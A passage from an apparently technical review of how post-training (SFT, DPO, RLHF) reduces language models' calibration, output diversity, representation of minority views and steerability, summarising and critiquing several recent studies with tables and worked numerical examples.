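Text-davinci-003 did stand out in giving a single option a probability above 0.99 on most questions. To find out whose opinions these were, Santurkar and colleagues adjusted each group's answers so that almost all the probability lay on the group's most common one. The model's answers were close to the adjusted answers of liberals and moderates, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. So it left out the disagreement even within the groups whose answers it most resembled. Of the four losses, this is the loss of minority views, in a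 form close to preference collapse.

Asking models to answer as a particular group would brought their answers only slightly closer to that group's. On 500 contentious questions, the researchers tried three ways of naming one of 22 groups in the prompt and kept the best result. Most models moved towards the named group, but by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had matched worst remained the worst matched. These results all concern multiple-choice answers. The tuned models declined to answer only 1–2% of the time in this format, although developers encourage them to avoid taking sides in conversation.

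A model can score low without having lost an opinion. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the answers of Llama-2-7B and its chat version were from those of 22 groups when each prompt named the group. The questions were the 500 contentious Pew questions and 133 from the General Social Survey, another long-running American survey. Lower distances are better.

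| Prediction | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Chat model | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base model after training on survey results | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat model after training on survey results | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Random resample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The chat model did far worse than a blind guess, which ignores the question. It often put most of its probability on one answer letter, such as "A", whatever the letter stood for. This is a severe loss of variety, but it does not reflect a political view. The base model barely beat the blind guess, so at this size it had little usable knowledge of opinion for tuning to remove. Larger base models have more. Llama-3-70B reached 0.138 on the Pew questions, about 27% of the way from the blind guess to the resampled respondents,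 but Suh and colleagues did not test a chat version of it.

Because the blind guess does so well, the earlier ranking is also harder to interpret. The highest scores in Santurkar and colleagues' comparison mostly belong to ada, a base model with 350 million parameters. It probably had no better knowledge of American opinion than models hundreds of times its size. A model that spreads its answers almost evenly is never very far from any group's answers, and post-training removes that advantage.

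Training on survey results brought the chat model nearly level with the base model on the Pew questions, though not on the General Social Survey. Because this training supplied about 70,000 answer distributions, the improvement is weak evidence that the chat model had kept the information all along. The base model's results are stronger evidence of existing knowledge. The survey training data named no age groups, but after training, the base model's predictions for a given age group were closest when the prompt named that group or a similar one. This pattern was absent before the survey training. The base model's weights apparently already held some knowledge of how opinions vary with age that ordinary prompts did not bring out.

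### Responses in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled a much larger record of behaviour, Psych-201. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments, including gambles, memory tests, moral dilemmas and economic games. Each participant's session is a written transcript of the instructions and everything the person saw and chose. In one experiment, participants see compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key if the word exists and another if it doesn't.

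The researchers give a model the transcript and compute its average log loss on only the person's responses, so the comparison is most relevant to text prediction among the four losses. The base model Qwen2.5-72B did best, with an average log loss of 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for the response a person gave.

Binz and colleagues compared how well base and tuned versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models predicted participants set aside for testing. The base model did better in almost every pair. Averaged over experiments, the gap, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values), was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models tuned to process images.

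By the usual convention, a d below 0.2 is small. If the losses followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the tuned model exceeds one from the base model 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. But d divides the difference in average loss by the spread of the losses, and that spread is larger because some responses are much harder than others for any model to predict. The two models can therefore differ consistently on the same responses even when d is small. Still, a d this small does mean that switching from a tuned model to its base model won't turn a poor simulation of people into a good one.

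The gap has grown with each generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from an average d of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the tuned models may also have improved, but by less. Binz and colleagues suggest that newer post-training methods widened the gap. This is plausible, but they compared generations of only one model family, and its developer changed many things at once.

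Overconfidence alone could produce such a gap in log loss, as it could with perplexity. But if post-training only sharpened the probabilities, the share of human choices that a model ranks first would stay the same. Binz and colleagues found that this share also fell in the experiments with a fixed set of options, so post-training must have changed which response some models ranked first, as it did for Llama 2 on the last words of stories. Sharpening may still account for much of the gap, because this result only rules it out as the sole cause.

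When Binz and colleagues put the plain transcript in the chat format that the instruction-tuned models had learned, these models did even worse, especially in the Qwen3 family. The plain format therefore had not put them at an unfair disadvantage.

The gap appeared in every domain and was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues point out that people reason with shortcuts and make systematic errors. A base model learns these from human text, and training on correct answers then overwrites them. On this account, some of the loss is the intended result of making a model reason better. The loss can also occur without training on human preferences, since a program can reward correct answers. Post-training can also move a model closer to people, as it did with Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on part of these data.

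The researchers also tested whether describing the participant improves prediction. They put an interview before the transcript that gave the person's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This had almost no effect on prediction for either base or tuned models (d between −0.02 and 0.02). The result may reflect a failure of steerability that post-training did not cause, or the description may add little once a model has seen fifty of the person's earlier choices in the transcript.

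### Repeated games

People often do things in games that they wouldn't recommend to others, such as bluffing or punishing an opponent at their own expense. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions in four kinds of multi-round game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In persuasion, a seller makes claims about a product and a buyer decides whether to believe them, over 20 rounds. In negotiation, the players haggle over a price. The fourth kind is ten-round versions of two textbook games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. The human players faced language models or strategies taken from one, but they weren't told this for certain.

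The prompt for each decision contained the rules, the history and the start of a line recording the decision. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". They correlated the probability of acceptance with what people did, and tallied which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They left out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, and pairs in which both correlations were below 0.3.

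| Setting | Human data | Base model ahead | Tuned model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated textbook games | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot textbook games | 2,416 games, about 93,000 decisions | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 1,001 problems, 28–31 people each | 28 | 62 |

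Across the four repeated settings combined, base models predicted people's decisions better than their tuned versions in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. The filters removed about half of the 480 possible comparisons. Without them, the count is 380 to 100. The differences were often large, and they were larger for larger models. In bargaining, Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people's decisions, while its tuned version had −0.03, no better than chance. Even the base model's predictions were far from accurate, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's decisions.

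Shapira and colleagues report a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a result this lopsided would arise by chance. The calculation treats all 235 comparisons as independent, but they aren't. The same pair can count up to four times, 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models, and some pairs share a base or tuned model. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because base models were ahead in all four games and in most comparisons within each of the largest model families.

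In the main comparison, base models received plain text and tuned models received their chat format. The base models won five times as often as the tuned ones when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat format. The researchers also reworded the instructions for bargaining and negotiation, asking for the decision of a selfish person, an emotional one or a novice, among others. Across ten usable wordings, the base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 105 to 3 with a wording that told the models to predict what a participant had decided. The loss is therefore more than a change in default output, since it persisted when the prompt requested human behaviour. With four other wordings, too few pairs gave usable answers, mainly because the base models no longer put enough probability on valid decisions.

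### Why the result reverses

In the last two rows of the table, tuned models predicted people's choices better than base models did. They were better in all 12 types of textbook game when people played only once, and in choices between two lotteries, where there is no opponent. Tuned models were also ahead in the first round of the longer games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models were ahead by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

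Shapira and colleagues explain this with the distinction between normative theories, which state how people should act, and descriptive ones, which state how they do act. Raters reward responses they approve of, so tuning moves a model towards approved behaviour. This improves the model's predictions of simple one-off decisions, where people behave roughly as theory recommends, but worsens its predictions over several rounds, where people retaliate, hold grudges and build reputations. As evidence, the researchers computed the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices, and an average correlation of 0.41 with the tuned models' predictions and 0.28 with the base models'. The reversal is also good evidence that tuning doesn't just make models worse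 at everything.

However, this explanation conflates social norms with game-theoretic ones. Raters approve of cooperation and fairness, but the equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to betray each other. A model that moves towards equilibrium has moved towards the textbook answer, which is not always cooperative or fair. Training on worked solutions or checkable answers could produce that shift without any human preferences. The experiment didn't measure what raters reward, so it doesn't test the theory that a preference objective suppresses the behaviour raters dislike.

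A simpler explanation, which does not depend on norms, is that tuned models may have become worse at picking up patterns in a person's earlier decisions, or more likely to treat each decision as a new problem. From the second round on, the prompt contains those earlier decisions, and a base model is trained to continue whatever pattern a text has established. This would explain both the first-round results and the advantage of base models in Psych-201, where every transcript contains the person's history. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play matters. One test would be to give both models a different player's history and see whether the base model's advantage disappears.

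The two accounts also need to explain why tuned models predicted lottery choices better than base models in Shapira and colleagues' test, while Binz and colleagues found them worse in every domain, including risky choices. The difference may come partly from the histories and partly from the scores. Suppose that in three problems 40%, 50% and 60% of people choose the first lottery. A model that predicts 5%, 50% and 95% has a perfect correlation with these shares, because it gets their order and relative spacing right. A model that predicts 45%, 50% and 50% has a correlation of only 0.87. Yet the first model's average log loss is 1.05 and the second's is 0.69 (lower is better), because the first model's overconfidence raises its log loss without reducing its correlation. A tuned model can therefore predict better than its base model which lottery people find more attractive and still assign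 worse probabilities to what they choose.

For the same reason, the game results show only whether a model distinguishes situations in which people act differently, which is one part of text prediction. They do not measure calibration. They also provide no information on minority views, because the researchers did not divide the players into groups.

### Random numbers and unpredictable play

None of these comparisons separates SFT from preference fine-tuning. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) comes closer. It compares the base model Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with Meta's tuned version and three models from Tulu, an open post-training recipe. One Tulu model had gone through SFT alone, one through SFT and DPO, and one through the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. All the tasks require variety, so the results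 concern the loss of output diversity.

The simplest task was to name a random whole number from 0 to 10. Across 1,500 answers per model, the base models chose numbers fairly evenly, while all the tuned models strongly favoured 7, with the SFT model the most even among them. The base models already produced 7 slightly more often than other numbers, and tuning amplified this tendency. For the smaller models, West and Potts also raised the sampling temperature until each tuned model's next-token distribution was at least as spread out as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less even, partly because much of the added randomness went to tokens that weren't valid answers.

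When asked for a list of ten such numbers, the tuned models covered the range more evenly but avoided repeats. They most often produced a list with no repeats, which would happen by chance only about once in 650 lists. The base models most often produced three repeats, which is also the most common result by chance.

This comparison uses a fair random draw as its standard, not human behaviour. People asked for a random number also favour 7 and avoid repeats, so if the standard were human behaviour, as in the other comparisons, the tuned models' answers might count as more human than the base models'. A model can therefore become less varied and more like people at the same time, and a loss of diversity on a task like this does not prove that it has lost information about people.

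In the next task, each model played rock-paper-scissors and a game in which it hid in one of seven places. Its opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move, so the best strategy was to choose each option with equal probability. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
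|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The scores fell during both SFT and DPO. SFT accounts for 55% to 62% of the drop from the base model to the DPO model in the hiding game, and about 30% in rock-paper-scissors. The final reinforcement learning stage added little to the drop, except in rock-paper-scissors at the smaller size. These results suggest that preference fine-tuning is not the only stage that makes models predictable, though they come from one base model and one recipe.

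West and Potts also held a small poetry contest. A 70B base model and two tuned 70B models each wrote five four-line poems on each of four subjects, and people compared the poems in pairs. On all four subjects, they judged one of the base model's poems the most original. If the three models had been equally likely to win, the base model would win on all four subjects in about one contest in 81. The poem judged most pleasant always came from a tuned model, and so did the favourite on three of the four subjects. Across all the poems, people's preferences had a weak positive correlation with pleasantness (0.34) and almost none with originality (−0.08). Preference data from similar judges would do little to reward originality. The contest is weaker evidence about output diversity, since a model whose poems are all alike can still produce an original one.

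### Predicting individuals and matching a population

Simulating an election requires the right total for each candidate, while a tutor needs to predict one pupil's next mistake. These aims can conflict. If 70% of people choose A and a model has no way to tell who they are, always answering A is right for 70% of individuals but simulates a population in which everyone chooses A. Answering A at random 70% of the time reproduces the population's split but is right for only 58% of individuals.

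The log loss avoids this conflict because it is a proper scoring rule, and a probability of 70% serves both purposes. But Binz and colleagues report only how well the models predicted individual responses, not whether the predictions added up to the right totals. The survey comparisons, by contrast, test only totals for whole groups, so a model could get every total right without being able to predict which members of a group hold which view.

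*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used records of economic games and answers to a personality questionnaire to test how well 20 models, including recent assistants such as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predict individuals and reproduce the variety among people. Models that did well at one did not always do well at the other. General-purpose models predicted the average response more accurately but made people too similar to one another. Models trained specifically on behavioural data kept more of the variety but were often worse at predicting individuals. Further training on diverse behavioural data improved both. The study compared general models with specialised ones rather than tuned models with their own base models. The missing variety in today's assistants is therefore consistent with a loss from post-training, but it would also appear if the pretrained models had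 never had that variety.

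## Training experiments that trace the losses to a stage

A difference between a base model and a finished assistant could come from any part of post-training. To find which part is responsible, researchers either measure a model after each stage or train several versions that differ in one respect. Most of these experiments concern output diversity, and a few concern calibration or minority views. The first widely read explanation misidentified the training method.

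### The mode-collapse dispute

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave less varied answers than the base model davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

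Fine-tuning did more than sharpen the base model's distribution. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense, but it followed the usual template until then. When the author changed a few words in the middle of a reply, the model usually still reached the same ending.

The post's author blamed RLHF in the original title, but published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Commenters there pointed to OpenAI's description of the method, FeedME, which is SFT on human demonstrations and on model responses that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. In 2023, others repeated the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, and found no collapse onto 97.

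RLHF could still have been an indirect cause. One commenter reported Jan Leike of OpenAI as saying that the top-rated responses came from a mix of earlier trained models, with very few from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, SFT on their responses could have passed on the narrowness.

Selecting responses by rating can also narrow a model without any reinforcement learning. Suppose that a response y gets the top score with probability q(y). The responses that survive the selection then have a distribution proportional to π(y) · q(y), and SFT pulls the model towards it. After k rounds in which each model learns from its own top-rated responses, the result is proportional to

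π(y) · q(y)^k.

This is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with a reward of log q(y) and β = 1/k. If one response gets top marks 40% of the time and another 20%, one round doubles the odds of the first relative to the second, and ten rounds multiply them by about a thousand. OpenAI has not said how many rounds it used, but the formula shows why "SFT" on selected responses can act like preference fine-tuning.

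RLHF can also cause extreme repetition. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI. His team had trained a model too hard to maximize a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

### SFT and RLHF on the same task

In a more controlled comparison, Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on about 120,000 posts with summaries and then by RLHF, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's, both in wording and in meaning as measured by sentence vectors. A third measure, based on contradictions between responses, showed no meaningful difference.

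The RLHF model also wrote better summaries, as judged by GPT-4, even of news articles, which were not in the training data. Models from another family, OPT, showed the same pattern of diversity at several sizes.

The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were only slightly more alike than the SFT model's. To test whether the reward model's preferences explained this, the researchers also drew 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. These summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, in both wording and meaning. The reward model's preferences alone therefore do not explain the extra similarity, which suggests that the reinforcement learning itself is responsible.

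Kirk and colleagues left the base model out of their diversity comparison, so their result does not show how much variety SFT had already removed. Slocum and colleagues cite that result in a presentation to support the claim that SFT models do not lose diversity, but it supports only the narrower claim that RLHF reduced variety further.

On a second task, following general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that their measures, which other researchers had designed for short texts, were the reason. Another possible reason is that the SFT model for this task had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, itself a product of RLHF, so its outputs may already have lacked diversity before RLHF.

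In their test of the KL penalty, raising β lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but surprisingly it also lowered their diversity. If training reached the exact optimum, a very large β would give back the SFT model with all its diversity. Diversity need not rise steadily as β increases, but the result suggests that these runs did not reach the optimum, so it is better evidence about RLHF in practice than about the objective.

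*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect the spread of next-token predictions and the variety of finished responses. A single diversity score can therefore miss part of a stage's effect.

### Diversity through the stages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues included the base model and followed diversity through every stage. They compared 13 published versions of Olmo 3 with seven billion parameters:

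- the base model
- three stages of Think, the version that reasons before it answers
- three stages of Instruct, which answers directly
- six versions called RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on rewards such as passing a program's tests

The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and questions on contested subjects. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 responses and used sentence vectors to measure how much they differed in meaning. For Think, they compared only the final answers, without the reasoning. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

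| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think lineage, nearly all the loss occurred during SFT, before any preference fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the SFT data, which came from only two other models. A model that learns to predict those examples well will write like the two models that produced them.

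In the Instruct row, SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT stage, not from the base model. That Think model had 38% of the base model's diversity left, and training on another 2.2 million examples, from a wider range of sources, raised this to 62%. Both the earlier drop and this rise are what one would expect from the log loss, which pulls a model towards the variety of its examples, whether that is lower or higher than its own. Because the second round also supplied a lot of new text, the rise does not prove that the lost variety had survived in the weights.

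DPO removed more from Instruct than from Think, partly because Instruct had more to lose. It also removed a larger share of what each model had left, 37% for Instruct and 11% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO changes a model little when the preferred and rejected responses are already close to what it would write. The two models were also trained on different preference data. Instruct's set was larger and included longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Because language models supplied much of this data, the experiment is better evidence about DPO as a method than about human taste.

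The averages also don't show that the stage with the largest loss varies by task. On TruthfulQA, Instruct's diversity fell 8 points at SFT and 48 at DPO. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested subjects, it fell 65 points at SFT and 11 at DPO. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, DPO raised it by 21 points and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines when and how sharply diversity collapses. Their comparison doesn't fully support this, because the published models were trained on examples that differ in format and content as well as in the number of sources. Isolating the effect of the number of sources would require training the same base model on two datasets that differ only in that number.

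Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little from the base model, so it is unsurprising that they kept most of its variety. This weakens the RL-Zero result as evidence that reinforcement learning can spare diversity, even though the training had no KL penalty. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt and the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. In a comparison of stories, a language model acting as judge preferred RL-Zero to the base model only about half the time.

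One RL-Zero version, trained longer on programming, is a better test. It solved about two thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, while the base model solved less than a fifth. Its correct programs had a structural diversity of 0.58, close to the base model's 0.59 and above Think's 0.53. In this case, reinforcement learning improved a skill considerably without making the correct solutions much more alike.

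### Wording and sampling settings

The tuned models often scored higher than the base model on variety of wording. For stories, the final Think model scored 0.80 for distinct word sequences, compared with the base model's 0.23, but its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's wording score may be low partly because it tends to repeat itself at low temperatures. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that wording and meaning both became less varied, so a study that measures only wording could find either a loss or a gain in diversity.

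Karouzos and colleagues sampled from all models at a temperature of 0.6, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95. They also ran the base model at its recommended settings and found that the shared settings reduced its diversity of meaning by 11%. They concluded that the sampling settings could not explain a loss of 62%.

That check covered only the base model, and these settings cut more from a distribution that is already narrow. In a choice between two tokens, a temperature of 0.6 raises the odds to the power 1/0.6, so an 80:20 choice becomes 91:9 and a 90:10 choice becomes 97:3. If the program then applies nucleus sampling, as is usual, it drops the second token in the 90:10 case because the first alone exceeds the 0.95 threshold. The same happens in any two-token choice where the first token's original probability is above about 85%.

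A base model that leans 80:20 will still produce both options, while a tuned model that leans 90:10 will produce only one. The tuned model is narrower, but the sampling makes the change look much larger. The true losses in the Olmo models may therefore be smaller than they appear in the table, and comparing the models at temperature 1 would measure the difference. The sampling settings matter less for ranking the stages by loss, although they could exaggerate the loss at whichever stage pushes the most choices past the 85% cutoff.

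### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues computed diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 responses and once for only the correct ones. If diversity falls across all responses but not among the correct ones, training has only removed errors.

The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, and MBPP is a second set of programming problems. The last column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

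| Task | All answers, base | All answers, Instruct | Correct answers, base | Correct answers, Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
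| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, most of the lost variety was in programs that did not work, so few users would miss it. On the other five tasks, most of the loss remained after excluding wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues' summary puts the remaining share somewhat lower than their detailed figures do, at 83% for IFEval and 57% to 64% for mathematics. It gives 38% for MBPP, which doesn't fit the detailed figures and may be the share of the loss that came from removing errors.

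The split is approximate because the second measure needs at least two correct answers to a prompt. The base model meets that condition on fewer and probably easier problems than Instruct does. If easy problems allow less variety, the base model's figure for variety among correct answers is too low, and the true narrowing is larger than the table shows.

Losing variety among correct answers can still reduce how much a model gains from voting, a common way to improve accuracy by drawing several answers and taking the most frequent one. With 16 answers to each GSM8K problem, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Much of the difference is due to Think's accuracy of 93%, which left little room to improve. But Karouzos and colleagues report that across the maths tasks, models with more varied correct answers gained more from voting than equally accurate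 models with less varied ones.

Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so this method cannot separate useful variety from errors. The judge preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, even though diversity of meaning had fallen by about 63%. Someone reading a single story would probably be happier with the tuned model, but someone who asked for 16 ideas would get fewer distinct ones.

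### A null result on style

One recent paper appears to show that RLHF is not to blame for the recognisable style of AI writing. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) counted 24 features, such as bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in the output of 17 models. He divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in human text and averaged the ratios. He found no statistically significant difference between the base and tuned models in four pairs, and concluded that alignment training does not make the style worse.

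| Pair | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The figures do not support that conclusion. In three of the four pairs, the tuned model's average ratio was more than twice the base model's. A high p-value means only that the test could not rule out chance, and with 24 features of very different sizes, the test could hardly have detected any difference. In the tuned OLMo model, headings marked with a # sign had a ratio of about 2,097, and this one feature accounted for 84% of the average.

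The design also provides only weak evidence about which training stage is responsible. None of the pairs separates SFT from RLHF, and the two Mistral models come from different releases (version 0.3 for the base model and 0.2 for the tuned one). All the text came from 15 essay prompts, so some of the headings and lists may reflect the kind of writing the prompts asked for. The study shows that base models already depart from average human text when they write essays, but not whether preference fine-tuning adds to this.

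### Why diversity and calibration can fail at different stages

In the Think lineage, diversity collapsed at SFT. The Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested remained calibrated after SFT but not after DPO. These results don't necessarily conflict, because diversity and calibration need not track the same thing.

Suppose a base model answers many history questions, and on each one it gives one date 70% of the time and another 30%, using ten answer formats equally often. If its more frequent date is right on 70% of the questions, the model is well calibrated. SFT on examples with a single format could remove the other nine without changing the 70:30 split. DPO could then turn the split into 99:1 on every question if raters prefer the more frequent date.

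| Stage | Chance that two responses differ in date or format | Confidence | Accuracy of the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| After SFT | 42% | 70% | 70% |
| After DPO | 2% | 99% | 70% |

In this example, SFT causes more than half of the loss of variety and none of the loss of calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning before they computed confidence, so a change of format would not have affected their score. Sentence vectors, however, depend on the content, structure and tone of a whole response.

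This fits the log loss used in SFT, which favours calibrated answers but also copies the narrowness of the examples.

This explanation is untested because neither study measured both properties in the same models. The two lineages also had different SFT data. Training on examples with only firm answers, including answers the model does not know, might damage calibration at SFT too. The Olmo 3 models are public, so researchers could test the explanation directly by measuring calibration at each stage.

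In the Tulu models that West and Potts tested, unpredictability in games fell at both SFT and DPO, so the loss of diversity is not always confined to SFT. The evidence so far suggests that SFT removes whatever variety its examples lack, and preference fine-tuning narrows what is left.

### One-sided training and steerability

The Olmo results show that responses became more alike, but not whose views disappeared. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whose views are lost by training models towards one side of a disagreement. Each question they used posed an everyday decision between two actions, which expressed opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as collectivism versus individualism.

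For each of the six dimensions, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, for a total of twelve runs per model and method. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. At least GPT-4.1 mini was already a tuned assistant, so the experiment measures what further one-sided training removes, not the total change from a base model. The researchers left all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics, out of the training data.

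The researchers tested the models throughout training with two kinds of prompts. A neutral prompt showed which side a model took by default. The other kind described one side's principle and told the model to answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both sides.

With all three methods, the models' default answers shifted increasingly towards the trained side. Under SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all the unseen questions long before they had finished one pass through the training examples. This happened for both ends of all six dimensions, even where a model had at first leaned the other way, and it carried over to work and family questions. The models also moved towards the trained side when they answered in their own words.

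This default collapse is unsurprising because every SFT example chose the same side, so the model minimised its log loss by always choosing that side. The DPO and RLHF comparisons were normally unanimous too. To imitate disagreement, Dierking and colleagues also reversed the verdict on a random 25% or 45% of the questions in some RLHF runs. If a reward model learned those proportions, then by the formula for the penalised optimum with β = 0.1, a model that started evenly split would choose the majority side 99.998% of the time with 25% reversed and 88% of the time with 45% reversed.

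The loss of steerability is more serious, because nothing in the training data required it. The models could initially take either side when told to, but as training went on they increasingly gave the trained side's answer even when told to take the other. At a fixed number of training steps, a weaker KL penalty made this worse in both RLHF and DPO. The minority view first disappeared by default and then became hard to obtain on request.

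A likely explanation for the RLHF result is that the KL penalty applied only to the training prompts. None of these contained an instruction to take a side, so the model's answers to such instructions could change without penalty. Sampling noise cannot explain the result, because each question had only two permitted answers and the researchers could calculate the expected reward and the KL penalty exactly instead of estimating them from samples.

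Some models that no longer picked the other side's answer from two options could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training. Multiple-choice tests, which the opinion studies mostly used, may therefore show a loss of steerability before it appears in ordinary conversation.

A model might fail to take the other side because it refuses to, or because it can no longer tell which answer belongs to that side. To distinguish these causes, Dierking and colleagues described a principle to the model and asked only which of the two answers expressed it. The model also got this question wrong in most cases where steering failed, so outright refusal explains only a small share of the failures. Brief further training on these questions restored much of the steerability, which suggests that at least some of the loss was reversible.

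SFT caused the same two failures as RLHF and DPO, so neither failure requires a reward model or a preference loss. But all the SFT examples were one-sided. If 60% of them had supported one side and 40% the other, the log loss would have been lowest at a 60:40 split, while the penalised objective at β = 0.1 would have turned the same proportions into about 98:2. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided data are enough to cause these failures, but it doesn't show how much of each view would survive if the three methods learned from people who disagree.

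## Attempts to recover the lost information from tuned models

A tuned model that does badly on a test may still hold the missing information in its weights. Researchers can test this by trying to recover the information, and the less new information the repair adds, the stronger the evidence that the model had kept it. For example, if adjusting one number corrects the model's confidence on thousands of separate questions, that is strong evidence, because one number cannot contain the right confidence for each question. Recovery after training on half a million new examples is weaker evidence, because the examples might contain everything that was lost.

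### Correcting confidence with one number

The smallest repair is to change the temperature. A temperature of T raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/T, so at T = 2.5 a 95:5 split becomes 76:24 and a 60:40 split becomes 54:46. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

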